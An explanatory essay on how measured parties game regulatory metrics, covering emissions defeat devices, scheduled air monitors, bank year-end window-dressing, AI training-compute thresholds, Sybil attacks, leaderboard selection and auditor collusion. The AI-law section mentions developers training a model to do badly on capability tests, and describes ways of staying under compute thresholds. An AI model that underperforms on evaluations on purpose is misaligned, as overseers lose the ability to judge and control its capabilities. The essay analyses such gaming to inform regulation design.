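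Contag and colleagues point out that software designed to cheat emissions tests can often mistake ordinary driving for a test, as long as it doesn't make the opposite mistake. The first error slightly reduces the car's performance, while the second could lose the manufacturer its certificate. The versions they studied kept the car in test mode until some reading ruled out a test. General Motors had exploited the same asymmetry in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so the engine could run dirtier with the air conditioning on without affecting the results. The company had to pay an $11 million fine and recall the cars.

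Mistaking ordinary driving for a test did eventually cause problems for Volkswagen. In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode on ordinary roads, meaning that f in the earlier example was too high. The engineers changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check on the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

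Contag and colleagues later examined 926 versions of engine software and found a potential cheating function of this type in 406 of them, spanning eight years. They also found a cruder, timer-based one in a Fiat 500X, which cleaned its exhaust less often once the engine had run for about as long as a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had earlier denied that its diesels had any mechanism for detecting a laboratory test.

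### How road measurements exposed the software

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, awarded West Virginia University about $69,000 to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable equipment to three cars and drove them over five Californian routes that included motorways, city streets and hills. One car exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The same two cars emitted roughly half the limit or less on the standard cycle in a California laboratory. After the scandal broke, WVU Today (2015) confirmed that both were Volkswagens.

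The researchers needed only three cars because they could compare each car's emissions in the laboratory with its emissions on the road. A laboratory test alone could not show whether a car was also clean on the road.

High emissions on the road did not prove cheating, however. The third car met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold in the hills. For more than a year, Volkswagen used this ambiguity to blame its own cars' results on driving patterns and technical faults. The EPA and its Californian counterpart asked increasingly specific questions, and the Californian agency ran more tests. Both agencies also threatened to withhold certificates for the 2016 models, which gave Volkswagen a reason to settle the matter. On 19 August 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told Californian officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers than on the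 road. Two weeks later, the company admitted using the software.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, and they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The company agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil settlements of $1.5 billion, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. These add up to $20 billion, or about $34,000 per car. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports about 11 million cars worldwide, 7.5 million of them in Europe. ICCT's *Ten Years After Dieselgate* puts the total cost to Volkswagen at over $34 billion.

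The criminal cases lasted much longer. A German court sentenced four former executives in May 2025 (Ara, 2025). French prosecutors cited an experts' report that Volkswagen had used the software under a "cost-benefit" strategy "approved by management" (Fortune, 2025). Volkswagen contests the French fraud accusations.

### Testing on the road

In response, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add evaluations designed to find such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act*. Volkswagen's settlement also required it to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it. European officials had started earlier. By October 2014, when ICCT (2014) published road measurements of 15 diesel cars, a European Commission working group was already preparing to add an on-road test to the approval process for new models.

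After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90 per cent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to the University of Michigan. Most of these results did not lead to a scandal like Volkswagen's, partly because the manufacturers had not hidden the functions responsible. They claimed legal exemptions, which exist because a car may sometimes need to reduce its emissions controls, for example on a hard mountain climb. A regulator that relies on banning cheating software therefore has to argue about which reductions are justified. If it sets a limit on road emissions, it can reject a dirty car without first proving what the software was for.

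A road test has to resemble how people actually drive. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, one of the Volkswagens in the West Virginia study averaged six times the emissions limit. But it was below the limit at a steady motorway speed on flat stretches, so a regulator who tested only under those conditions would have passed it.

Road tests also need a tolerance. Emissions vary with hills, traffic and the state of the exhaust filter, and the West Virginia results for the third car show how much a single steep route can affect a reading. A strict laboratory limit could fail a car whose maker had done nothing wrong. If a regulator accepts road emissions of up to twice the laboratory limit, cars that emit 35 times the limit fail, but a manufacturer can deliberately design one that emits 1.9 times the limit. In practice, the tolerance becomes the new limit.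 The regulator can tighten it as equipment improves, but that does not help with driving conditions that the rules exclude, such as extreme cold, where the test sets no limit.

A better test for new models also doesn't take old cars off the road. ICCT (2025) estimates that 16 million diesel cars with suspicious emissions are still in use in Europe, 11 million of them with extreme emissions. The estimate covers cars sold between 2009 and 2019, so it reflects earlier failures and is a poor guide to how newer models perform.

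### Air monitors that run one day in six

Volkswagen's software had to detect when a test was happening, but some regulators publish their test dates. The EPA uses a network of monitors to judge whether American counties meet its standards for particulate matter, the fine particles in polluted air. Many of these monitors collect particles on filters, which staff must gather and analyse by hand. To save money, the EPA let many sites run only one day in six, on dates it published a year at a time. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to study pollution on the other five days.

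The satellite measured particles over ten-kilometre squares at about 10:30 each morning, whether or not the monitor below was running. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013 around 1,193 sites in 563 counties. The air contained 1.6 per cent more particles on average on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Particle levels hardly differed among the five unmonitored days.

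The gap varied widely around the average. Zou found a gap of more than 7 per cent when a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and none when they had been far below it. A county that fails the standard faces tougher permits for its factories and may lose federal money for roads, so the gap appeared when local officials had the most to lose.

Few ordinary explanations fit a six-day pattern. Weekday traffic cannot produce it, because a six-day cycle moves steadily through the days of the week, and controlling for weather made no difference. Zou found no gap around sites that measured particles every day, or at more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. The second result suggests that the limit mattered, not the dates themselves. At 490 sites where the EPA's one-day-in-six monitoring ended, the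 gap was about 2.1 per cent while the monitors ran and closed after they stopped.

After those closures, pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days, compared with sites in the same state that stayed open, and barely changed on other days. Local people had apparently been cutting pollution on monitoring days without shifting it to other days. The gaming therefore made the air slightly cleaner one day in six and no dirtier on the rest, but it made the recorded average too low. If the satellite gap carries over to ground readings, a county with a recorded average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, would have a true average of about 15.2 with the typical gap and about 15.9 with a persistent gap of 7 per cent.

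It is less clear who was responsible. A single factory has little influence over a county's readings and usually doesn't know the previous month's results. Local governments do know them, and can issue warnings on days of bad air that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Across 346 cities and other areas, Zou found that officials were 10 per cent more likely to start a warning on a monitored day, which accounts for about 100 of 6,232 warnings. This is direct evidence that officials acted, but it explains only a little of the gap.

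Industry may explain more of the gaps. Large gaps were more common in counties with many makers of wood products, whose plants run at about 60 per cent of capacity and can easily move a day's work to another day. Coal power plants pollute far more, but they often run around the clock, and turning them down for a day would be costly. Zou could not observe any factory change its output, so this explanation relies on where the gaps appeared.

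Monitoring more often seems to help. At sites monitored one day in three, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra tests didn't help in the earlier example because they didn't affect the operator's ordinary running, whereas each extra day of monitoring here leaves one fewer unmonitored day. Doubling the frequency doubles the cost of cleaning up for the monitor, and once monitoring is daily, a county has to keep its air clean every day to look clean. The comparison is not an experiment, since the EPA often monitors more frequently in more polluted places, and Zou still found some gaming at one-day-in-three sites that were far from any daily monitor.

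Unannounced random dates could also work in principle, but would be awkward for staff who collect filters by hand. According to EPA figures from 1993, daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day. Across the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule, the difference was about $12 million a year. Automatic continuous monitors would remove the need for a schedule, but Zou calculated that at the existing pace they would not cover the whole fine-particle network until 2035.

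## Splitting firms, repeating tests and staying under thresholds

A county whose air is monitored one day in six needs its air to look clean on about sixty days a year. If one of the world's largest banks wanted to look less dangerous, it needed to do so on only one day, because regulators have judged how much damage a bank's failure would do mostly from its balance sheet on the last day of the financial year.

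### Banks that shrink in December

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the Basel rules, decided that banks whose collapse would harm the world's financial system should hold extra capital. It calls these banks global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. Each large bank reports 13 indicators, such as its total size and the face value of its derivatives, and supervisors combine them into one score. Fixed thresholds divide the scores into buckets, and crossing one changes a bank's capital requirement by 0.5 to 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets.

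A trading bank can easily shrink much of its balance sheet for a few days. For example, it can let its repos, which are short loans secured on bonds, expire before 31 December and start new ones in January. Regulators call this *window-dressing*. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) cites an estimate that repo volumes at EU banks fall by about 12.5 per cent just before the end of a quarter and by 25 per cent at the end of the year.

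The December dip alone does not show that banks are gaming the G-SIB score, because festive-season trading is unusual and bank levies and several other rules also use year-end figures. To isolate the effect of the score, Naylor and colleagues followed 70 of the largest banks from 2010 to 2022 and compared those near bucket thresholds with the rest. A bank just above a threshold can drop into a lower bucket with a modest cut, while a bank in the middle of a bucket gains nothing from the same cut. Before the G-SIB rules took effect in 2016, the two groups behaved much alike in December. Afterwards, the banks near thresholds cut their derivatives significantly more.

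The study attributes about €30 trillion of year-end reductions to the score. That is the contracts' face value, far more than the banks could lose on them, but it equals about 5 per cent of the global total and half of the December fall. These derivatives make up only 6.67 per cent of a bank's score. The results for repos were in the same direction but statistically weaker.

Window-dressing also harms banks that don't do it, because each bank's score depends on its share of the total. Suppose ten banks each hold €10 trillion of derivatives. If one of them halves its holding for the reporting date, the total falls to €95 trillion. That bank's share drops from 10 to 5.3 per cent, and each of the others' shares rises to 10.5 per cent. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that year-end contractions lowered capital requirements for up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and kept three of them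 off the G-SIB list.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the year, preferably of daily values. If a bank cuts an indicator by 10 per cent for the last five of 250 working days, its year-end value falls by 10 per cent, but its daily average falls by only 0.2 per cent. To lower the average by 10 per cent, the bank would actually have to be 10 per cent smaller all year. An average of month-end values gives much weaker protection. A bank could shrink for five days at the end of every month, cut its average by the full 10 per cent and still run at its normal size on the other 190 days.

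Experience with another Basel rule, the leverage ratio, suggests that daily averages work. The ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. EU banks could calculate it from quarter-end positions, while some other jurisdictions required daily averages. A study that Naylor and colleagues cite found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks under the averaging rule.

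The Financial Services Forum (2024), which represents the largest American banks, objected that frequent averaging would bring no marginal benefit, and that the Committee had found window-dressing in only one of 13 indicators and in only three of the six years it examined. Three other industry bodies, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, also disputed that the evidence was robust. Their doubts about motive are reasonable, since the causal evidence is strong only for derivatives. But year-end scores are lower than scores calculated from neighbouring quarters, and averaging would correct that whatever the cause. If the cause is mostly seasonal, averaging will make the scores more accurate without changing what banks do in December.

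In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window-dressing and a consultation on the wider scoring method. It had originally proposed to start the transition in January 2026. Regulators in the United States, which has its own version of the surcharge, announced changes for eight banks in March 2026. *G-Sib capital surcharge*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, examines how averaging would change those banks' incentives. By 1 December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its surcharge rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

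Daily averaging leaves the thresholds in place. A bank that finds in early December, with 20 working days left, that its average is 1 per cent too high can still get under the threshold by cutting the indicator by 12.5 per cent for the rest of the year. This is more expensive than shrinking for a day, but a bank close to a threshold may find it worthwhile. A charge that rose smoothly with the score would remove the jump at each threshold.

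Some indicators are also hard to average. Payments and trading volumes are already annual totals, so they need no change, but assets without a market price are difficult to value every day. The Basel Committee considered using month-end values for such items and warned that banks might then concentrate their window-dressing on them. It also expected to keep using year-end size to decide which banks outside the main sample must publish their indicators. The threshold was €200 billion. *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026) describes a move to raise it to €350 billion, which would cut this additional group by 60 per cent. Fewer banks would bear the cost of reporting, but those just above €350 billion would have a new reason to shrink in December.

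Averaging may have a downside for the banks' customers too. *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* suggests that averaging could calm repo markets at year-end but also reduce the balance-sheet capacity banks offer. A bank that can no longer hide part of its business for a day may do less of it throughout the year.

### Thresholds in AI law

Banks grow again in January because the business is profitable, but an AI developer may be able to stay under a threshold permanently and still sell a product the rule was meant to cover.

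Recent AI laws identify the most powerful models mainly by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this before training starts, whereas there is no agreed test of how dangerous a model is. Two American states also use revenue, so that the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them.

| Law | Threshold | What goes into the count |
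|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Computation that improves the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Original training and the developer's later modifications; revenue includes affiliates |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as in California |

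Compute is an imperfect guide to capability. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters a model uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in its training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek published both figures for its V3 model in December 2024: 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold, yet V3 rivalled the leading American models on many tests. This shows that a capable model can fall below the threshold, but it is not evidence of avoidance, because American export rules restricted DeepSeek's supply of chips and gave it a good reason to use less compute.

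Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer a question. A developer can therefore get better answers from the same model, without adding to its training compute, by letting it reason for longer. A developer can also use *distillation*, which trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. New York's legislature anticipated this in a bill it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

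The revenue test does not cover a company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has no product to sell. In California, such a company would still have to publish some information about a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework.

A developer cannot get under California's revenue threshold by setting up subsidiaries, because the law adds up the revenue of all companies under common control. Independent companies that work together by contract are harder to deal with, for example when one trains a model and another improves it. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose four companies in turn each add 30 per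 cent to the compute of the model they receive. If each compares its work only with the model it received, none reaches a third, but the final model has taken 2.9 times the original compute to train.

The developer could also divide the work between models. Three specialised models of 8 × 10²⁴ operations each would stay under the EU threshold, and a simple program could send each question to the right one. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities and reach. That makes avoidance less reliable, but it also makes it harder for an honest developer to know whether its model will be designated.

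Avoidance of training-compute thresholds is still mainly a prediction. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, so that threshold had not stopped developers from building large models. Developers who stayed just below it would be hard to detect, because only a few companies train the largest AI models and many do not publish their compute. By contrast, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) had records on a whole economy when they studied France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees, and they found a conspicuous cluster of firms just below that size.

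Nvidia designed AI chips to stay under the thresholds in American export controls. In October 2022 the government restricted chips that combined high computing power with a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second between chips. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing power and a transfer rate of 400. This was lawful, and Nvidia said openly that the chip met the rules. A year later the government dropped the transfer-rate test and set limits on computing power and on computing power per unit of chip area. It added the second limit to stop buyers from assembling many small chips into an equally powerful system. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less computing power but faster memory than its best-known restricted chip. Fast memory is especially useful for running trained models.

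A regulator could respond to gaps in compute thresholds by lowering the thresholds or counting more kinds of computation. Lower thresholds would cover smaller developers whose models pose little risk, and counting more kinds of computation would require records that companies may not keep. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Developers would then have more reason to game the capability tests that follow, for instance by training a model to do badly on them.

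### One actor under many names

California can add up the revenue of affiliated companies because company registers record who owns what and a court can demand any ownership information they lack. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, examines what happens without any such authority in networks of computers that store copies of one another's files. A user who keeps copies on five computers is protected if one fails, but not if all five are the same machine under different names.

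Suppose a network tests each newcomer by setting a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer one minute to solve. If everyone has to answer at the same time, an ordinary computer can support one identity, while an actor with a thousand times as much computing power can support a thousand. The number of identities an actor can present is at most its resources divided by the resources needed for one. If the network tests newcomers at different times, this limit disappears, because the same computer can solve one puzzle after another. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't help either, since an actor with enough accepted identities can use them to vouch for more. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, one actor can always pose as many unless all participants have nearly equal resources and coordinate their tests.

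If the network made the puzzle ten times harder, the rich actor could create only a hundred identities, but the change would shut out every honest participant with an ordinary computer. A test based on resources cannot exclude the rich actor's extra identities without also excluding poorer people.

False names can also defeat mechanisms that are otherwise incentive-compatible. *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) studies auctions of several items in which each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Bidding honestly is always best in these auctions if nobody can use a false name.

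Suppose a government sells two radio licences this way. Firm A values each licence at $6 million, or $12 million for both. Firm B needs both and values the pair at $8 million. If both firms bid honestly, A wins both licences and pays $8 million, because B would have gained that much in A's absence. Now suppose A bids through two shell companies, each offering $6 million for one licence. Without the first shell, B would win both licences and gain $8 million. With the first shell in the auction, the other bidders gain only $6 million, the value of the second shell's licence. The first shell therefore pays the $2 million difference, and the second pays the same amount for the same reason. A gets both licences for $4 million instead of $8 million.

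The licences can also go to the wrong firm. If A valued each licence at only $3 million, B should win. But if each of A's shells bids $8 million for one licence, they win both and pay nothing, because each shell's bid makes the other shell appear to impose no loss on other bidders.

The government could sell the licences only as a pair. A second name would then be useless, and A would again pay $8 million. But if the two $6 million bids came from separate firms, neither could outbid B alone, so B would win with a value of $8 million, even though the licences were worth $12 million in total to the other two. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of several items can simultaneously make honest bidding under one name the best choice for everyone, always give the items to those who value them most, and never leave a bidder worse off for taking part.

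A trusted authority can often stop people from using several names. The United States holds a lottery each year for H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers. Until 2024, an employer paid $10 to register a worker, and every registration counted as a separate entry. In the lottery of March 2023, the immigration service selected about a quarter of the entries, so a worker with four employers had roughly a 68 per cent chance of being selected. There were 758,994 eligible registrations, of which 408,891 were for workers with more than one. Some had several real job offers, but the service suspected that some employers had colluded. The service then began drawing workers, identified by passport number, instead of registrations. The next year, eligible registrations fell to 470,342, and only 47,314 were for workers with more than one, although the number of people in the lottery hardly changed.

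That check added little burden because anyone applying for a visa needs a passport anyway. Such checks can do more harm when people may lack documents. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied a large randomised experiment with subsidised food in the Indian state of Jharkhand, where officials began to require fingerprint checks against a national identity database. By itself, the requirement did not reduce theft from the programme, because much of that theft had not depended on false identities. But it excluded some genuine recipients, and it cut benefits by about 10 per cent for households that had not previously registered an identity number.

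Strict identity checks also make real people's names more valuable. An actor that can no longer invent a hundred applicants can pay a hundred people to apply on its behalf, much like buying votes in an election. Each name costs more than a shell company would, but it passes the check.

### Choosing the best of 27 attempts

Some rules let an actor try repeatedly, so it doesn't need false names. Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good versions of an AI model in a test and publishes only the best score. If random errors in the scores follow a bell curve, the published score will on average be two standard deviations of that error above the versions' true level. The first few attempts provide most of the gain. The best of three scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of a hundred 2.5.

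Meta privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into a ranking similar to the one used in chess. Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and choose which result to make public. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with those companies.

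They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to show how noisy the scores were. One scored 1,052, the other scored 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Their simulation suggested that testing ten versions could raise the best score by about 100 points.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that private testing was open to every developer and that it had publicly described the policy a year earlier. It also said that the simulation did not separate luck from quality, since a developer's versions may really differ, and choosing the best of them is then legitimate. LMArena was probably closer to the truth about the size of the luck. With 3,000 votes per version against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about six points, so the best of 27 equal versions would score about 13 points too high. With 400 votes per version, it would score about 35 points too high.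 Both figures are well below 100 points, though either could change a model's rank when the leaders are close together.

Access also gave firms data they could train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than a third. In an experiment, the researchers trained a model on more of this data, and its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its score on a general-knowledge test did not rise. LMArena disputed their figures for the share of open models.

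Llama 4 illustrates the difference between luck and adaptation. Meta publicised a second-place ranking for an "experimental" version that it had tuned for conversation. The released version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference between the two versions clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and tightened its rules. It has since labelled the scores of newly released models as preliminary until they receive enough votes after release. It rejected the proposal to publish the scores of every private version, arguing that scores for models nobody can use would mean little.

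If a developer selects the best-scoring of 27 equally good versions, a new round of votes returns its expected score to the true level, because the luck that got it selected doesn't carry over. This requires more votes, and the published ranking may be wrong until they are collected, which is when a new model gets most of its publicity. Singh and colleagues proposed limiting each developer to three private versions. That would reduce the expected excess from 2 standard deviations to 0.85, but the site would have to detect when a partner company submitted a fourth.

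Medical research has long had a similar problem, because researchers can measure many outcomes in a trial and report the most flattering one. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart treatments that an American government institute had funded. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two found one. Other things changed over the same period, including the treatments available for comparison, so registration may not explain the whole fall.

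Registration and a second test don't stop a developer from searching for a high-scoring version elsewhere. A company can build a private copy of the Arena with its own hired raters and submit only the version they like most. If the raters resemble the site's users, that version will keep its high score when fresh votes arrive, even if its answers are no more accurate.

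## Influencing the people who measure

A developer can hire private raters to choose its best model, but the site still scores that model using new votes from strangers. Many governance metrics depend on far fewer people. One inspector may write a plant's safety report, and a committee of five may decide how much an accident counts. A firm that wants a better score can approach these people directly.

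### The price of an honest report

The standard economic model of this problem comes from Tirole (1985), *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a draft of a paper published the following year. The model has a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who knows more about the agent's work than the principal does. In the licensing scheme, these are the regulator, the plant and the inspector. Tirole's own examples include a government, a contractor and the defence department, and the economics profession, a PhD student and the student's adviser.

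If the regulator could see every payment and favour that passed between inspector and plant, a fixed salary would be enough. The inspector would gain nothing by lying, and the regulator would learn as much as if it had inspected the plant itself. Tirole's argument depends on transfers the principal cannot see, which he expects will usually take forms other than money. In his example, a supervisor checks a sample of a worker's output for faults, while the employer sees only that the goods arrived. The supervisor and the worker do best if the supervisor reports few faults and they share the gain. The employer then learns nothing and might as well not hire a supervisor. The employer does better if it later sees some evidence of quality and can tie the supervisor's pay to it.

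Suppose a bad report would cost the plant L. The plant will pay up to L to avoid it, but hiding a payment is wasteful, so the inspector receives only a share k of what the plant spends. The regulator can offer a bonus w for each bad report. An inspector who takes a bribe is caught with probability q and then loses D. The inspector stays honest if

w + qD ≥ kL.

In the licensing scheme, L is the value of the licence, $3 million. If k is 0.6, the plant can offer the inspector something worth $1.8 million. If the inspector has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and would then lose a career worth $2 million, qD is $200,000. The bonus must make up the difference, so it has to be at least $1.6 million. The regulator pays it only when a plant fails the inspection, so if one plant in twenty is unsafe, the average cost is $80,000 per inspection.

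That may be more than the regulator can afford. It could instead reduce what a plant loses by failing an inspection, for example by requiring repairs costing $500,000 rather than revoking its licence. The largest bribe is then worth $300,000 to the inspector, and a bonus of $100,000 is enough, but an unsafe plant stays open during the repairs. Or the regulator could pay no bonus and accept some collusion. A small firm that can safely get only 5 per cent of its bribe to the inspector can offer a benefit of $150,000, so the inspector fails it rather than take the risk. A company with forty plants can offer a well-paid job in another city. If that raises k to 0.9, the inspector gains $2.7 million by passing the plant. The inspections would then catch unsafe small firms and miss unsafe large ones.

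The case for a large bonus also depends on inspectors being able to hide evidence but not invent it. If they can invent it, a $1.6 million bonus gives them a strong reason to fail a safe plant, or to threaten to.

### Auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. Under rules the state's High Court introduced in 1996, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules had safeguards on paper. For instance, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

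Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. Each of these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending partly on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

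Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old rules. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant as within the limit.

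The new rules cut false passes by about 80 per cent. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain this, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of that difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good evidence that the extreme readings were genuine.

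The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. A plant slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money to get under it.

Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers' readings at the same plants. About 30 per cent of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could clean up for the day.

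Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. They found that when accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution jumped at plants under the new rules but not at the others. The gap between the highest and lowest fee was only 17,500 rupees, or about $350, and a plant facing closure could easily have offered more. The bonus probably worked because the other changes had already made bribery difficult. An auditor with a randomly assigned client could not win repeat business by being lenient, and an unannounced visit might expose a false reading within days.

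In 2015 the Gujarat regulator issued new guidelines that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Automatic monitors in China

A designer might try to do without an auditor where a machine can measure performance. China's central government partly judges city leaders on air quality, but until 2012 the cities' own environmental bureaux collected the data and sent it to the capital without any outside check. The bureaux could leave out the dirtiest hours or report lower numbers. From 2012 the government connected monitoring stations to a system that transmitted readings in real time and raised an alert when nearby stations disagreed.

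Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, identified when monitoring was automated in 123 cities with 654 stations. Immediately afterwards, reported levels of PM10, the particles up to ten micrometres across, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average after automation. The method of measuring PM10 had not changed, and satellite data showed no jump in actual pollution. A city could have hidden past cheating by switching in a season when pollution was falling. In the cities that waited for the government's deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results, which held up under other ways of handling the weather data.

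Cheating was common but far from universal. Of the 74 cities with enough data to study individually, 33 had a statistically significant jump. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air tended to under-report more. Residents had also been basing decisions on the false figures. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after automation, although publicity about pollution at the time may have caused some of the increase.

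Automation protected the data after a sensor produced it, but city officials still ran the stations, and some sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes took it out when the readings became implausibly low. In 2016 the central government therefore handed the stations to six private companies, each responsible for cities in several provinces. It chose the companies by tender and paid them itself. An official said at the time that this would reduce local interference.

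The cities could still buy other things from the same companies. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) examines 431 contracts that local environmental bureaux signed with the six companies between 2015 and 2018, mostly for extra monitoring stations outside the national network. After the reform, the chance that a city signed a contract in a given quarter with the company running its national stations rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five companies. The rate before the reform was 12.5 per cent. The increase appeared only in cities whose leaders were young enough for promotion.

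After a city signed such a contract, the pollution recorded at its stations fell, but satellite estimates did not. Local officials also took less action against polluting factories within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid between 65 and 130 per cent of the reform's gains in these cities. They did not observe anyone tampering with a sensor, and the cities that signed these contracts differed from the rest, particularly in being more polluted. Satellite estimates are also less precise than ground readings. An innocent explanation would still have to account for the timing, the gap between station and satellite readings, and the link with promotion.

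China had adopted two of the measures from Gujarat, so the cities neither chose their monitors nor paid them for monitoring. The side contracts restored the financial tie that these measures were meant to remove. They raise k in the inequality because a contract for real equipment is legal, easy to explain and worth nearly its full value to the company. The central government could have barred the six companies from selling to the cities they monitored, but Fisman and colleagues speculate that this might have discouraged companies from bidding for the monitoring work. If so, the government would have had to pay more for monitoring, which is another form of the cost of honesty in Tirole's model.

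### The World Bank's ranking of countries

A monitor may also depend on the parties it measures because they own or fund the organisation it works for. From 2003 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual report that came to rank 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments reformed laws to raise their rankings and advertised those rankings to investors. These governments are also the Bank's shareholders and clients, and some paid it for advice on raising their scores.

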